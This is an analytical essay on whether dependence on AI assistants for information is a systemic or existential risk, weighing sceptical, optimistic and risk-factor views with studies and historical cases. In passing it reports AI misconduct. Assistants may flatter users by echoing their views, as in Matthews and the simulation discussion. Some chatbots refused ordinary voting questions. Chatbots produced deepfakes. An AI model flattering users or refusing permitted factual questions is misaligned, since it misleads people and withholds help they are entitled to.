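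AI could remove that need through a series of steps that each make commercial sense. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that hand the decisions to faster and cheaper AI. Workers who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want. The companies that gain from these changes use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of more people.

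People might end up comfortable but powerless, in an economy that grows quickly while serving purposes other than theirs. Or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues count both outcomes as a huge loss of human potential. The first is harder to classify, because someone who cares mostly about how well people live might not call it a catastrophe, while someone who cares about humanity choosing its own future would.

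They think the loss could be permanent because terrible regimes have always depended on people. Regimes that stole property and committed genocide still needed human labour, and they eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A system that AI could run by itself would not have that weakness. This explains why a bad state might last when earlier ones did not, but only if AI can do nearly everything. If a regime still needed people to repair its power stations, for example, those people could refuse.

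Dependence on AI for information contributes to this risk in two ways. First, people stop building skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This makes AI replace those skills sooner and makes the replacement harder to avoid. Among doctors and reporters, it could lead to knowledge collapse. Second, people can only organise against losing their influence if they understand that they are losing it, and many will ask about this using an AI assistant whose owner profits from the change.

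Kulveit and colleagues think many people might notice that they were losing influence, but that noticing would not be enough, because the pressures on each institution spread to the others. For example, voters who wanted to protect jobs would need a government that companies had not already won over. An honest AI assistant could help these voters by explaining clearly what was happening. But methods that make an individual AI system do what its designers want would not solve the problem, because people could lose their influence even if every system behaved perfectly.

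The theory requires much more than dependence on AI for information. A country's citizens could get all their news from one AI assistant and still have jobs and a government that acts on their votes. They could also lose their economic power while still getting good information from newspapers.

### A higher standard for a more dangerous world

Epistemic security is a society's ability to keep forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions under pressure or attack. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, argued that a democracy needs reliable information to coordinate its response to a pandemic or to climate change. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, went further and argued that people who work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should treat epistemic security as a priority.

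Seger argues that the minimum level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising. A country can therefore fall below the minimum even if its information stays as good as it has ever been. The argument does not rely on public knowledge being in a terrible state or about to get much worse.

Suppose officials take three weeks to discover and correct the false answer about fever. In that time, the outbreak grows about fourfold if infections double every ten days, but 128-fold if they double every three days. The officials are equally competent and the public equally well informed in both cases, but a delay that is tolerable with the slower disease is disastrous with the faster one. If new technology makes dangers faster or deadlier, societies will need to catch their errors sooner to stay as safe as they were.

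In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger describes someone who receives an emergency text warning of a possible nuclear strike on the nearest big city. The person first thinks the message may be fake, and has no real way to find out. People will not take shelter if they doubt a genuine warning, and they and their leaders may panic if they believe a false one.

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Center for Emerging Technology and Security gathered 30 experts to work through four imaginary crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one of these, a bank run, in detail. Hostile states spread exaggerated but partly true reports about British banks over a long period. Then small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up. People rush to withdraw their money, banking systems buckle,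 and when one bank needs help from the Treasury, the public concludes that the rumours were right. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent.

A bank run shows that beliefs can do damage directly, since a healthy bank can fail if enough people think it will. Another of the four crises is closer to information dependence: a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in a country that depends on it. Exercises like these show that a chain of events is possible and where someone could interrupt it. They provide little evidence of how likely it is, and none of the four crises comes close to ending humanity. Seger's own argument concerns global catastrophe, not existential risk.

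### Persuasion without a takeover by machines

An older argument from online forums concerns tools that are good at changing minds. In the 2020 post *Persuasion Tools*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether such tools could bring humanity to a point of no return before anyone built a machine able to seize power. Software that chooses what people read, or talks to them individually, might make them reason worse as a group or lock them into an ideology. They would then be unable to manage more powerful AI sensibly when it arrived, and the future would already be largely decided, even if no AI had goals of its own.

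Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes thought powerful persuasion was worth studying as part of existential risk, but was unsure whether to call it a separate threat or one factor in how the world might change over the next decade or two.

Dependence on AI assistants strengthens this argument because it gives a persuader an audience that has stopped looking elsewhere for information. Competition might weaken the argument, because the efforts of rival groups with equally good tools may cancel out. But those efforts might also leave each group stuck with different beliefs and less able to cooperate than before. In either case, the argument holds only if persuasion is powerful and its effects last.

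### Why dependence is mostly a risk factor

The authors need different premises, and only some of them need dependence on AI for information.

| Premise | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues | Seger | Kokotajlo and Barnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-universal dependence | Helpful | Yes, on AI for work and decisions too | No | Wide influence is enough |
| 2. Failure or capture | One harm among several | No | Some threat to information | Somebody uses AI to persuade |
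| 3. Weaker correction | Yes | Yes | No, if the danger outpaces existing correction | Yes |
| 4. Disaster or bad state | Another disaster | Bad state | Another disaster | Either |
| 5. Permanence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the fourth premise involves another disaster, such as a disease or a war, dependence is an existential risk factor rather than an existential risk itself. The disaster kills people, and the failure of information makes it harder to stop. Dependence would be part of the existential catastrophe itself only if the outcome were a bad state that humanity could never leave.

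A risk factor can still matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a disease that will end civilisation unless governments contain it. If governments with good information fail to contain it one time in ten, the existential risk from this disease is 0.5%. Suppose they fail six times in ten when their source of information fails, and that this happens in one in five such outbreaks. The existential risk is then 1%, so dependence has doubled it, even though dependence cannot kill anyone by itself. The same weakness could raise the risk from nuclear war and from misaligned AI, so fixing it might reduce several dangers.

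But dependence could also lower the total risk. If the assistant works so well that governments normally fail only one time in twenty, and it breaks down in only one outbreak in twenty, the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.4%, which is less than the original 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. But calling dependence a risk factor requires comparing how much the source helps when it works with how much it hurts when it fails.

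### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to quantify such harms. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk and recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

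For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming nobody would take new precautions against AI risks, then assuming people would take practical, affordable ones.

In the study, false or misleading information from AI had an estimated 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). With precautions, the estimate fell below 10%. False or misleading information ranked fifth of the 24 risks by average severity. Even with precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was above 5% for every risk, including overreliance on AI and the loss of a shared sense of reality.

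None of these categories closely matches information dependence. "Overreliance" includes emotional attachment to chatbots as well as trusting them in an emergency. "Loss of consensus reality" refers to people believing different things because of personalised falsehoods, which is almost the opposite of a whole country believing the same wrong answer about fever.

Overreliance came 8th when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only 20th by severity. The two rankings come from different questions and partly different groups, since everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming their worries, but only those who claimed relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance may come to mind easily, or that it worries people for reasons the severity scale misses. Timing could be one such reason, since a bad answer can kill people within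 five years, but a society would probably take longer than that to lose most of its experts.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in Ord's work. It could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or damage such as a global breakdown of truth and trust. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts were to rate each outcome by its most severe type of harm. An AI error that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count, although $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and Covid-19 killed several times as many. The top level also includes existential threats and permanent authoritarian rule, but we cannot tell from the 12.8% how much of it the experts assigned to those.

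The estimates may be too high even for this lower threshold. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a stricter threshold for catastrophe of 800 million deaths. Participants in those tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

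## The view that scale and substitution keep the harm limited

Countries keep functioning even though people often believe false things. Sceptics about the dangers of information dependence expect this to remain true when the false beliefs come from AI assistants, for two reasons. Their scale argument is that wrong answers do little harm, even if nobody corrects them, because few people act on them. Their substitution argument is that people will correct wrong answers by turning to other sources once an assistant misleads them or stops answering.

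### How a widespread error becomes a small harm

The scale argument has three steps. First, few people get their information from AI alone, so a wrong answer reaches only part of the population, and many of those people also hear the right answer. Second, few people who hear only the wrong answer change their minds, and fewer change what they do. Third, even when most people in a country have believed something false, its institutions have seldom collapsed permanently.

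*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the November 2026 midterm elections. It also describes tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who asked chatbots and AI search summaries practical questions about voting. Some models refused to answer, but answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were generally right about 92% to 95% of the time.

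The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If each of the 8% asked one such question, between 1.1 and 1.7 million people got a wrong answer. If one in twenty of them failed to vote because of it, which is a guess, that would be between 50,000 and 90,000 people across fifty states. That could decide a close local race but would not stop the country from governing itself.

The 8% is probably too low for this purpose, because people can read an AI answer without opening a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by a foundation of American political consultants in which about two in five voters had already received election details through an AI search summary. Using that share instead of 8% would multiply the number of wrong answers by five. But only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information,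 so most presumably had another source they trusted more.

A bigger problem is that an average accuracy of 95% can describe two different situations. In one, 5% of the people who ask any given question get a wrong answer, and their neighbours can correct them. In the other, everyone gets correct answers to nineteen questions and the same wrong answer to the twentieth. If the twentieth question is about the deadline for registering to vote, everyone who asks is misinformed in the same way (a common-mode failure), and the calculation above does not apply. Real errors fall somewhere in between. Greene found that the models were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so some groups of voters faced more errors than others.

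Sceptics also point to elections as a test of how much harm deliberate falsehoods do. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted that AI fakes would overwhelm voters. The best-known American fake was a phone message imitating President Biden's voice, which a street magician made in 20 minutes for a dollar. But according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about pet-eating and the relief effort after two hurricanes.

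Campaigns have since used AI on a much larger scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The figure measures what campaigns paid to show the ads and is not evidence of whether the ads changed votes.

### Why few people change their minds

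*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the fullest case for the second step. It reviews evidence from elections, where campaigns have spent heavily to change minds and researchers have often measured the results. American campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle. Yet two political scientists, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments on advertising and contact with voters in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Nine experiments of their own also averaged zero.

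Repeated exposure also had minimal effect in another experiment, in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. A third team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on what those people knew, whom they favoured or whether they voted.

One explanation comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose work Simon and Altay rely on throughout. He argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. They compare a claim with what they already think, consider how reliable the source has been, and demand good arguments before changing their minds much. They are often too cautious, preferring their own hunches to other people's information without reason. In a combined analysis of studies covering 194,000 participants in 40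 countries, people were good at telling true news from false, and usually erred by doubting true stories.

Actions are harder to change than beliefs. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs about politicians but hardly affect how people intend to vote. Campaigns that tell smokers to quit do much less than raising the price of cigarettes. In the disease example, a mother who wrongly believes that her child can't spread the infection without a fever may still keep the child at home because the child feels ill or the school requires it.

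A similar argument applies to false material online. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) identify three common mistakes in public debate: that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content, that algorithms are mostly to blame for this exposure, and that social media is a main cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They reviewed the research and found that exposure is low on average, and that much of it occurs among a small fringe who go looking for such material. David Rothschild, a co-author of the paper, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are very rare.

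Other researchers disagree. Scientific American described a vigorous academic debate about the size of the problem. It cited a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people thought. Even when average exposure is low, a falsehood can cause serious harm if the few people who believe it are violent or powerful.

### Countries that survived being wrong

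For the third step, the sceptic can point to many errors that whole countries shared. For nearly half a century, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which makes sudden infant death more likely. Parents had good reason to trust this advice, and millions followed it. In a 2005 review, the epidemiologist Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated that systematically reviewing the evidence in 1970 might have saved more than 10,000 babies in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, North America and Australasia. Once researchers had established the danger, health services reversed the advice and deaths fell sharply. No hospital system collapsed, and parents kept taking their babies to doctors.

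This supports the sceptic's claim about institutions, but the deaths of 50,000 babies are hardly a limited harm. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is a worse case. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the government took grain from the countryside based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved, yet the Communist Party remained in power. An institution can therefore survive an error that kills millions of the people it governs, so its survival is little evidence of how much harm was done.

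Both errors were also limited in ways that an error from a worldwide AI source might not be. Researchers could compare how babies slept and how many died in several countries. When China needed grain in 1961, it bought wheat from Canada and Australia, where officials had not made the same mistake. The historical record supports the third step best when some part of the world still has better information.

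### Adding up harms and disabling a society

Many small harms can add up to a large total without stopping a society from functioning. Suppose wrong answers from AI make a million people each lose one day's work over a year, because they book the wrong train or fill in the wrong tax form. That is a real loss of a million working days, but nobody outside their families notices. If the 200,000 people who run the hospitals, power stations and water supply all lost the same five days instead, the total would be the same, but people would die.

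The scale argument works well against the first kind of harm but badly against the second. Multiplying an assistant's millions of users by its error rate gives an alarming number, but that number is a poor measure of the first kind of harm because most errors are trivial, affect different people at different times and get corrected. The second kind depends less on how many people act on an error than on who they are and whether they act together. A wrong answer about disinfecting drinking water could do great damage by convincing only a few hundred people if they were the engineers in charge.

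Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis lies between the two, because its small harms add up to a collapse. The sceptic can reply that a society recovers from such harms as fast as they occur. That recovery depends on people finding better information after each harm, which is the subject of the substitution argument.

### The substitution argument

According to the substitution argument, people whom an AI assistant misleads or abandons will turn to rival assistants, ordinary search engines, experts, news organisations and each other, just as readers can buy a different newspaper when theirs prints nonsense. Because users can leave, a company that lets its assistant mislead them will lose money, so competition also makes large failures less common.

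Simon and Altay support this view by pointing to how reputations work. They think a news source that used AI to mislead its audience would not survive if its competitors exposed it, and that people have long kept communication useful by rewarding good informants and punishing liars. Most people also follow a few news sources they trust and come across other information by accident. Simon and Altay add that some people will reject AI assistants because the answers contradict their politics, as conspiracy theorists already reject Wikipedia. Those people may be wrong about most things, but they would still be using other sources if the assistant failed.

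Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason to expect limited harm. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies because organisations needed that long to change how they worked. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to discover its weaknesses and keep alternatives running. The comparison fits chatbots less well than automated factories, because anyone can start using a chatbot within a minute without reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor still count a polluted information environment and a declining free press among the systemic risks of AI, and they consider such risks more important than the sudden catastrophes that others fear.

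Substitution could limit even a common-mode failure, which the scale argument does not cover. But it works only if somebody notices the failure, an independent alternative exists, and switching to it is easy.

#### Someone has to notice

Users notice an outage, but they usually don't notice a false answer, since they asked because they didn't know. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Surgery is an example, because patients often can't tell whether they needed the operation. Much of what people ask an assistant is similar. A man who catches the new disease from a visitor without a fever has no way to connect his illness with the answer the visitor read a week earlier, so he sees no reason to look elsewhere, however good the other sources are.

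Not everybody has to notice an assistant's mistakes, though, because one researcher who tests assistants can warn millions of users, as Greene did for voting questions. This is the sceptic's best reply. It works where somebody already knows the right answer, as election officials know when the polls close, but in the first weeks of an epidemic nobody has a list of correct answers to test an assistant against.

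People also cannot count on the assistant to detect a fake for them. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

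#### The alternative has to be independent

Suppose a parent does become suspicious of the fever answer. She asks a second assistant and gets the same reply, because rival models share many of their errors. The local paper gives the same answer because its reporter asked the first assistant, and her sister, who read the paper, repeats it. After checking three more sources with little effort, the parent is more confident in the false answer than before. In this case substitution makes things worse, because she would have been better off keeping her original doubt.

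A careful newspaper would have called a hospital, since it has a reputation to protect. But even a well-meaning newspaper can pass on false material. Ahmed writes that in October 2026 OpenAI reported it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of these stories, and a reader who turned to them from an untrustworthy chatbot would have had no warning.

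#### Switching has to be cheap

Replacing an assistant may take one person ten minutes but a whole country far longer. Suppose a health ministry has 500 telephone operators who can each handle 100 calls a day, or 50,000 in total. If the assistant went down and two million households called, the ministry would need 40 days to answer them. Even if everyone knew about the failure and the ministry's advice was correct and independent, most people couldn't get it in time.

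Preparation can reduce this burden. In an epidemic, a ministry can publish its advice on the radio and on a simple web page, which can reach more people at almost no extra cost. That works for questions everyone shares, such as whether to close the schools, but not for a diabetic who wants to know how the infection affects her own medicine. A conversation with an assistant is hardest to replace for personal questions like hers.

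The conditions hold to different degrees for the four kinds of harm that a source can do.

| What goes wrong | Does someone notice? | Is there an independent alternative? | Is switching cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error shared by everyone | Late, unless someone already knows the answer | Only among sources that did not use the same AI | Usually, once people doubt the answer |
| Deliberate control | Late, because whoever controls the source hides it | Yes, if rivals are beyond the controller's reach | Usually, unless a government blocks the rivals |
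| Sudden outage | At once | Yes, if rivals do not share the same equipment | For a few people, but not for everyone at once |
| Gradual loss of expertise | Hardly at all | Less each year | Less each year |

Substitution protects people best against an outage at one company, especially if rivals have spare capacity. It protects them least against the gradual loss of alternatives. Competition may even speed up that loss, since a newspaper that loses its readers to a good assistant closes even if its reporting is sound.

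### Two arguments that pull against each other

A sceptic who uses both arguments has to explain why people would resist a false answer but accept its correction. If most parents ignored the assistant's advice about fever because they ignore most advice, many of them will also ignore the ministry when it announces that children without a fever are infectious. The finding that people are too ready to doubt true news strengthens this objection.

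In Mercier's account, people change their minds quickly when sources they consider competent agree with each other, or when someone gives them a good argument. False answers would then spread slowly and corrections quickly, as long as the corrections come from trusted sources. But this undermines part of the scale argument, because it implies that a trusted source can change beliefs on a large scale, and that source might be the assistant.

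### Whether the evidence fits a source that people trust

The main reply to the sceptics is that their evidence may not apply to a single source that nearly everyone consults and trusts. Most of it concerns unsolicited messages from many sources that people had some reason to doubt.

Simon and Altay give some of the reasons themselves. When Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022, people believed it at once because they trusted the journalists who reported it and the reports agreed. Laboratory studies show that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard several times, but the effect disappears if they distrust the source. People would not have that protection against repeated mistakes by an assistant they trust. In a 2024 survey, when chatbots were newer and less accurate, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news. Simon and Altay expected that trust to grow as the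 systems improved, although they thought how persuasive an assistant was would still depend on its sources.

How easily people are persuaded also depends on the question. A voter watching an ad usually has a party, values and years of opinions about the candidates, all of which make persuasion harder, while a parent asking whether a new disease spreads without a fever has no opinion to defend. The zero effect in Kalla and Broockman's experiments is good evidence that assistants will struggle to turn conservatives into socialists, but much weaker evidence about their influence on what people believe about medical advice, polling places or the safety of tap water.

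The findings of Budak and colleagues fit the parent's case poorly for a different reason. They are reassuring because much of the false content goes to people who want it, but the parent wants the truth and gets a false answer because she looked where she normally finds it.

Simon and Altay also argue that one wrong answer from a chatbot is little different from the inaccurate things friends and relatives say every day, which people cope with perfectly well. This is true for one person and one answer, but people cope with their friends' mistakes partly because different friends make different ones. If every friend had the same wrong idea about fever, ordinary conversation would reinforce it.

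Experiments on political advertising cannot rule out that a trusted assistant would mislead a population, but this does not prove that one would. Some of the evidence on AI favours the sceptics. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, conversations with a language model greatly reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in a true one, a secret CIA programme called MK Ultra. If models persuade mainly by giving good evidence, true answers have an advantage over false ones. Simon and Altay leave open whether true answers have this advantage, because a model can also select accurate facts to support a bad conclusion.

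Political campaigners have begun to study AI assistants' answers and how to change them. According to Xinhua, Run for Something, a left-wing American group, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change them. A group on the right studies which sources the models cite most. Campaigners have spent billions on ads that persuaded hardly anyone, so their interest is weak evidence that assistants sway voters. But a campaign that changes an assistant's answer about a candidate reaches everyone who asks, whereas an ad has to win over each viewer separately.

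## The view that shared AI sources improve public knowledge

In early 2026 several writers argued that AI assistants could repair some of the damage that people blame on social media. They expect assistants to draw people towards evidence and expert opinion, and so bring their views closer together. They welcome the fact that millions of people get much the same answer, while those who see a systemic risk worry about it.

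In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews calls a medium "diverging" if its spread makes people's pictures of reality differ more, and "converging" if it makes them more alike. The printing press was diverging because it let readers compare rival texts and see where they contradicted each other, which a twelfth-century monk could rarely do. Social media is also diverging, because its algorithms pick different material for each user.

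Matthews thinks AI assistants are converging on similar answers. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X argued about whether she had tried to run him over. Some asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

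The philosopher Dan Williams made a related case in March 2026, in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to everyone else, and that language models shift it back. Williams therefore calls them "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams also compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials (Hvylya, *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*). Companies chasing profits may now be building something similar by accident. But Williams calls the thesis highly speculative and says it rests mainly on personal use of language models, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage*.

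### Why assistants might draw people towards the evidence

Matthews attributes the convergence to an assistant being a central system. It behaves in basically the same way for everyone until users give it instructions or background, and few users change it much.

In a March 2026 essay republished by Asia Times, the economics blogger Noah Smith adds that a Democrat who discusses politics online mostly talks to other Democrats, while an AI assistant is trained on text by both parties. Its answers are therefore closer to the average view in the country than to the average view among anyone's friends. This could explain why assistants pull people together, but not why they would pull people towards the truth, since the average of everything people have written about vaccines is not what immunologists think.

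Commercial pressure might push AI companies toward accuracy. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that these companies build first for businesses, whose lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers, and that the general public benefits from the same models. Williams also expects profit, reputation and legal risk to discourage false or partisan output. Social media companies, by contrast, earn money when people keep scrolling, whether or not what they read is true.

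Finally, Williams argues that AI assistants can correct people more patiently than experts, who are busy and often seem condescending. An assistant can spend an hour answering one parent's particular doubts about a vaccine, and the parent doesn't lose face by changing their mind. In some experiments, conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which supports this argument.

However, assistants agree less than the Minneapolis example suggests. Smith cites a study by Renault and colleagues of 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service, between February and September 2025. When both rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%,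 while the humans agreed with each other 64% of the time. People probably ask for checks on unusually disputed posts, and newer models may do better, but two people who took an argument to different assistants in 2025 could easily have still disagreed afterwards.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to estimate the effect on public opinion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published on 28 March 2026. James Rosen-Birch, who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), describes the method as follows:

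1. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of them a language model playing a member of the public. Half received opinions based on survey data and half did not.
2. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with each of the mainstream assistants.
3. Burn-Murdoch then averaged each user's original opinion with the assistant's response, giving the original opinion a weight of 80% and the response 20%.

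The survey data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

Burn-Murdoch found that every assistant nudged people away from the extremes, according to results quoted in From Arse to Elbow's critical blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026). Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, which moved most users to the right but made conservative hardliners more moderate. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled about as hard towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe conspiracy theories, such as claims that elections are rigged or that vaccines cause autism. The assistants almost never agreed with such claims.

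The third step matters most for interpreting the results. It amounts to this rule:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × assistant's answer

The table applies the rule to three invented users on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), with an assistant whose own position is −2.

| User's old opinion | Assistant answers −2 to everyone | Assistant moves halfway towards the user | Assistant echoes the user |
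|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.4 | −9.2 | −10 |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| +10 | +7.6 | +8.8 | +10 |

If everyone gets the same answer, the distance between the two extremes shrinks by 20%, from 20 points to 16, because the simulation's rule sets that amount. The simulation therefore shows where the assistants' answers fall, but not how far a real person would move. Applied ten times in a row, the rule would remove about 89% of the disagreement between any two people, an implausibly large effect for ten conversations.

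Burn-Murdoch defended the 20% weight by citing an experiment on AI persuasion published in *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that experiment were told to persuade people, whereas an ordinary assistant is not. Rosen-Birch also objects that nobody has shown that one language model's reaction to another reliably predicts how people react.

The table also shows why flattery matters. An assistant that moves halfway towards each user has half the effect, and one that simply agrees has none. The simulation may have captured some of this, because half its users had opinions that an assistant could echo. But Matthews, who considers flattery the biggest reason to doubt the theory, suspects it becomes serious mainly after a user has given an assistant a lot of background, as people do over months. Lazanski and Stiff (2026), in *AI and the Future of Finding Information*, discuss how assistants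 could deepen polarisation by tailoring reality to each user, much as social media does.

The word "moderate" is also a problem. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, From Arse to Elbow reported that the survey data exaggerated the differences between the parties, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. It is hard to describe a nudge away from that position as a move away from extremism. The midpoint between two parties can also be far from expert opinion. Newspapers that gave climate scientists and lobbyists equal space were moderate in that sense, but they were misleading. The finding about conspiracy theories is more convincing than the rest because it doesn't depend on the 20% rule or on where anyone places the political centre.

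### When dependence would lower the risk

If these writers are right, depending on AI could make a catastrophe less likely. A government fighting an epidemic needs millions of people to accept the same facts quickly, which is difficult if they each get their news from different strangers.

How much shared AI sources improve public knowledge depends on what people would otherwise use. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the same chatbot can look good or bad depending on the comparison. In the studies Tappin discusses, most of them on older versions of ChatGPT, chatbot users were better informed than people who got no information, about as well informed as people who searched the web, and sometimes worse informed than people who read expert sources. The case for shared AI sources is therefore strong for people who would otherwise have scrolled through a feed, but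 weak for those who would have read the health ministry's website.

The same comparison can show how reliable an assistant has to be. In the earlier example of a disease that could end civilisation, governments failed 10% of the time without AI, 5% with a working assistant and 60% when it broke down. Dependence lowers the risk only if the assistant breaks down less often than this:

(10% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 9% of outbreaks

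Now suppose social media has divided the public so badly that governments without AI would fail 20% of the time. The limit rises to 15 / 55, or 27%, so even a rather unreliable assistant would be an improvement. But if dependence also drives other sources out of business, governments might fail 90% of the time when the assistant breaks down, and the limit falls to 15 / 85, or 18%. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for dependence depends on how bad the other sources of information are now and how many of them will survive.

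Social media, the alternative to shared AI sources, may do less harm than writers hopeful about AI fear. Williams wrote in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025) that stories blaming low-quality posts for recent politics exaggerate how easily people are manipulated and idealize older media. From Arse to Elbow notes that the gap between Democrats and Republicans began to widen in the 1970s, long before social media. Reversing the effects of social media would repair only part of the damage if other causes also contributed.

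The benefit could also be small if AI rarely changes people's minds, which is the reason sceptics give for doubting that it will do much harm. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a May 2026 preprint, predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that AI will reinforce their existing habits.

Tappin adds that widespread use of AI changes the alternatives, since the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. In twenty years, an assistant could therefore be better than every other source because the good ones had closed. A study done then would show that the assistant helped people, but would not account for the loss of those sources.

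### Three networks and one war

The United States has had shared news sources before. Matthews cites audience figures showing that in the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. The networks wanted the largest possible audience, so they avoided unusual opinions, and they relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and other official sources. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) credits this system with broad agreement about basic facts and widespread trust in institutions, but says it also helped the government wage a war justified with lies.

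In August 1964 the American government announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days. The second attack almost certainly never happened. But all three television networks got the story from officials, so a viewer who changed channels to check it heard the same account and gained little further evidence. Within days Congress had authorised the president to use force, with only two members voting against.

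A shared source can spread a correction just as widely. When the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers in February 1968 that the Vietnam War was a stalemate, his statement mattered because so many people watched and trusted him. By then about 20,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese had died. Matthews points out that such moments were rare. In 1961 CBS had fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later a reporter could say the same things without trouble, because public opinion had already changed.

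More channels might not have prevented the error about Vietnam. Americans had cable news and the web by 2003, and most still believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In both cases the public lacked sources with independent evidence. An AI assistant in 1964 could have told a sceptical viewer that North Vietnam denied the second attack, which would have been an improvement on the evening news, but it could not have worked out who was right from officials' statements.

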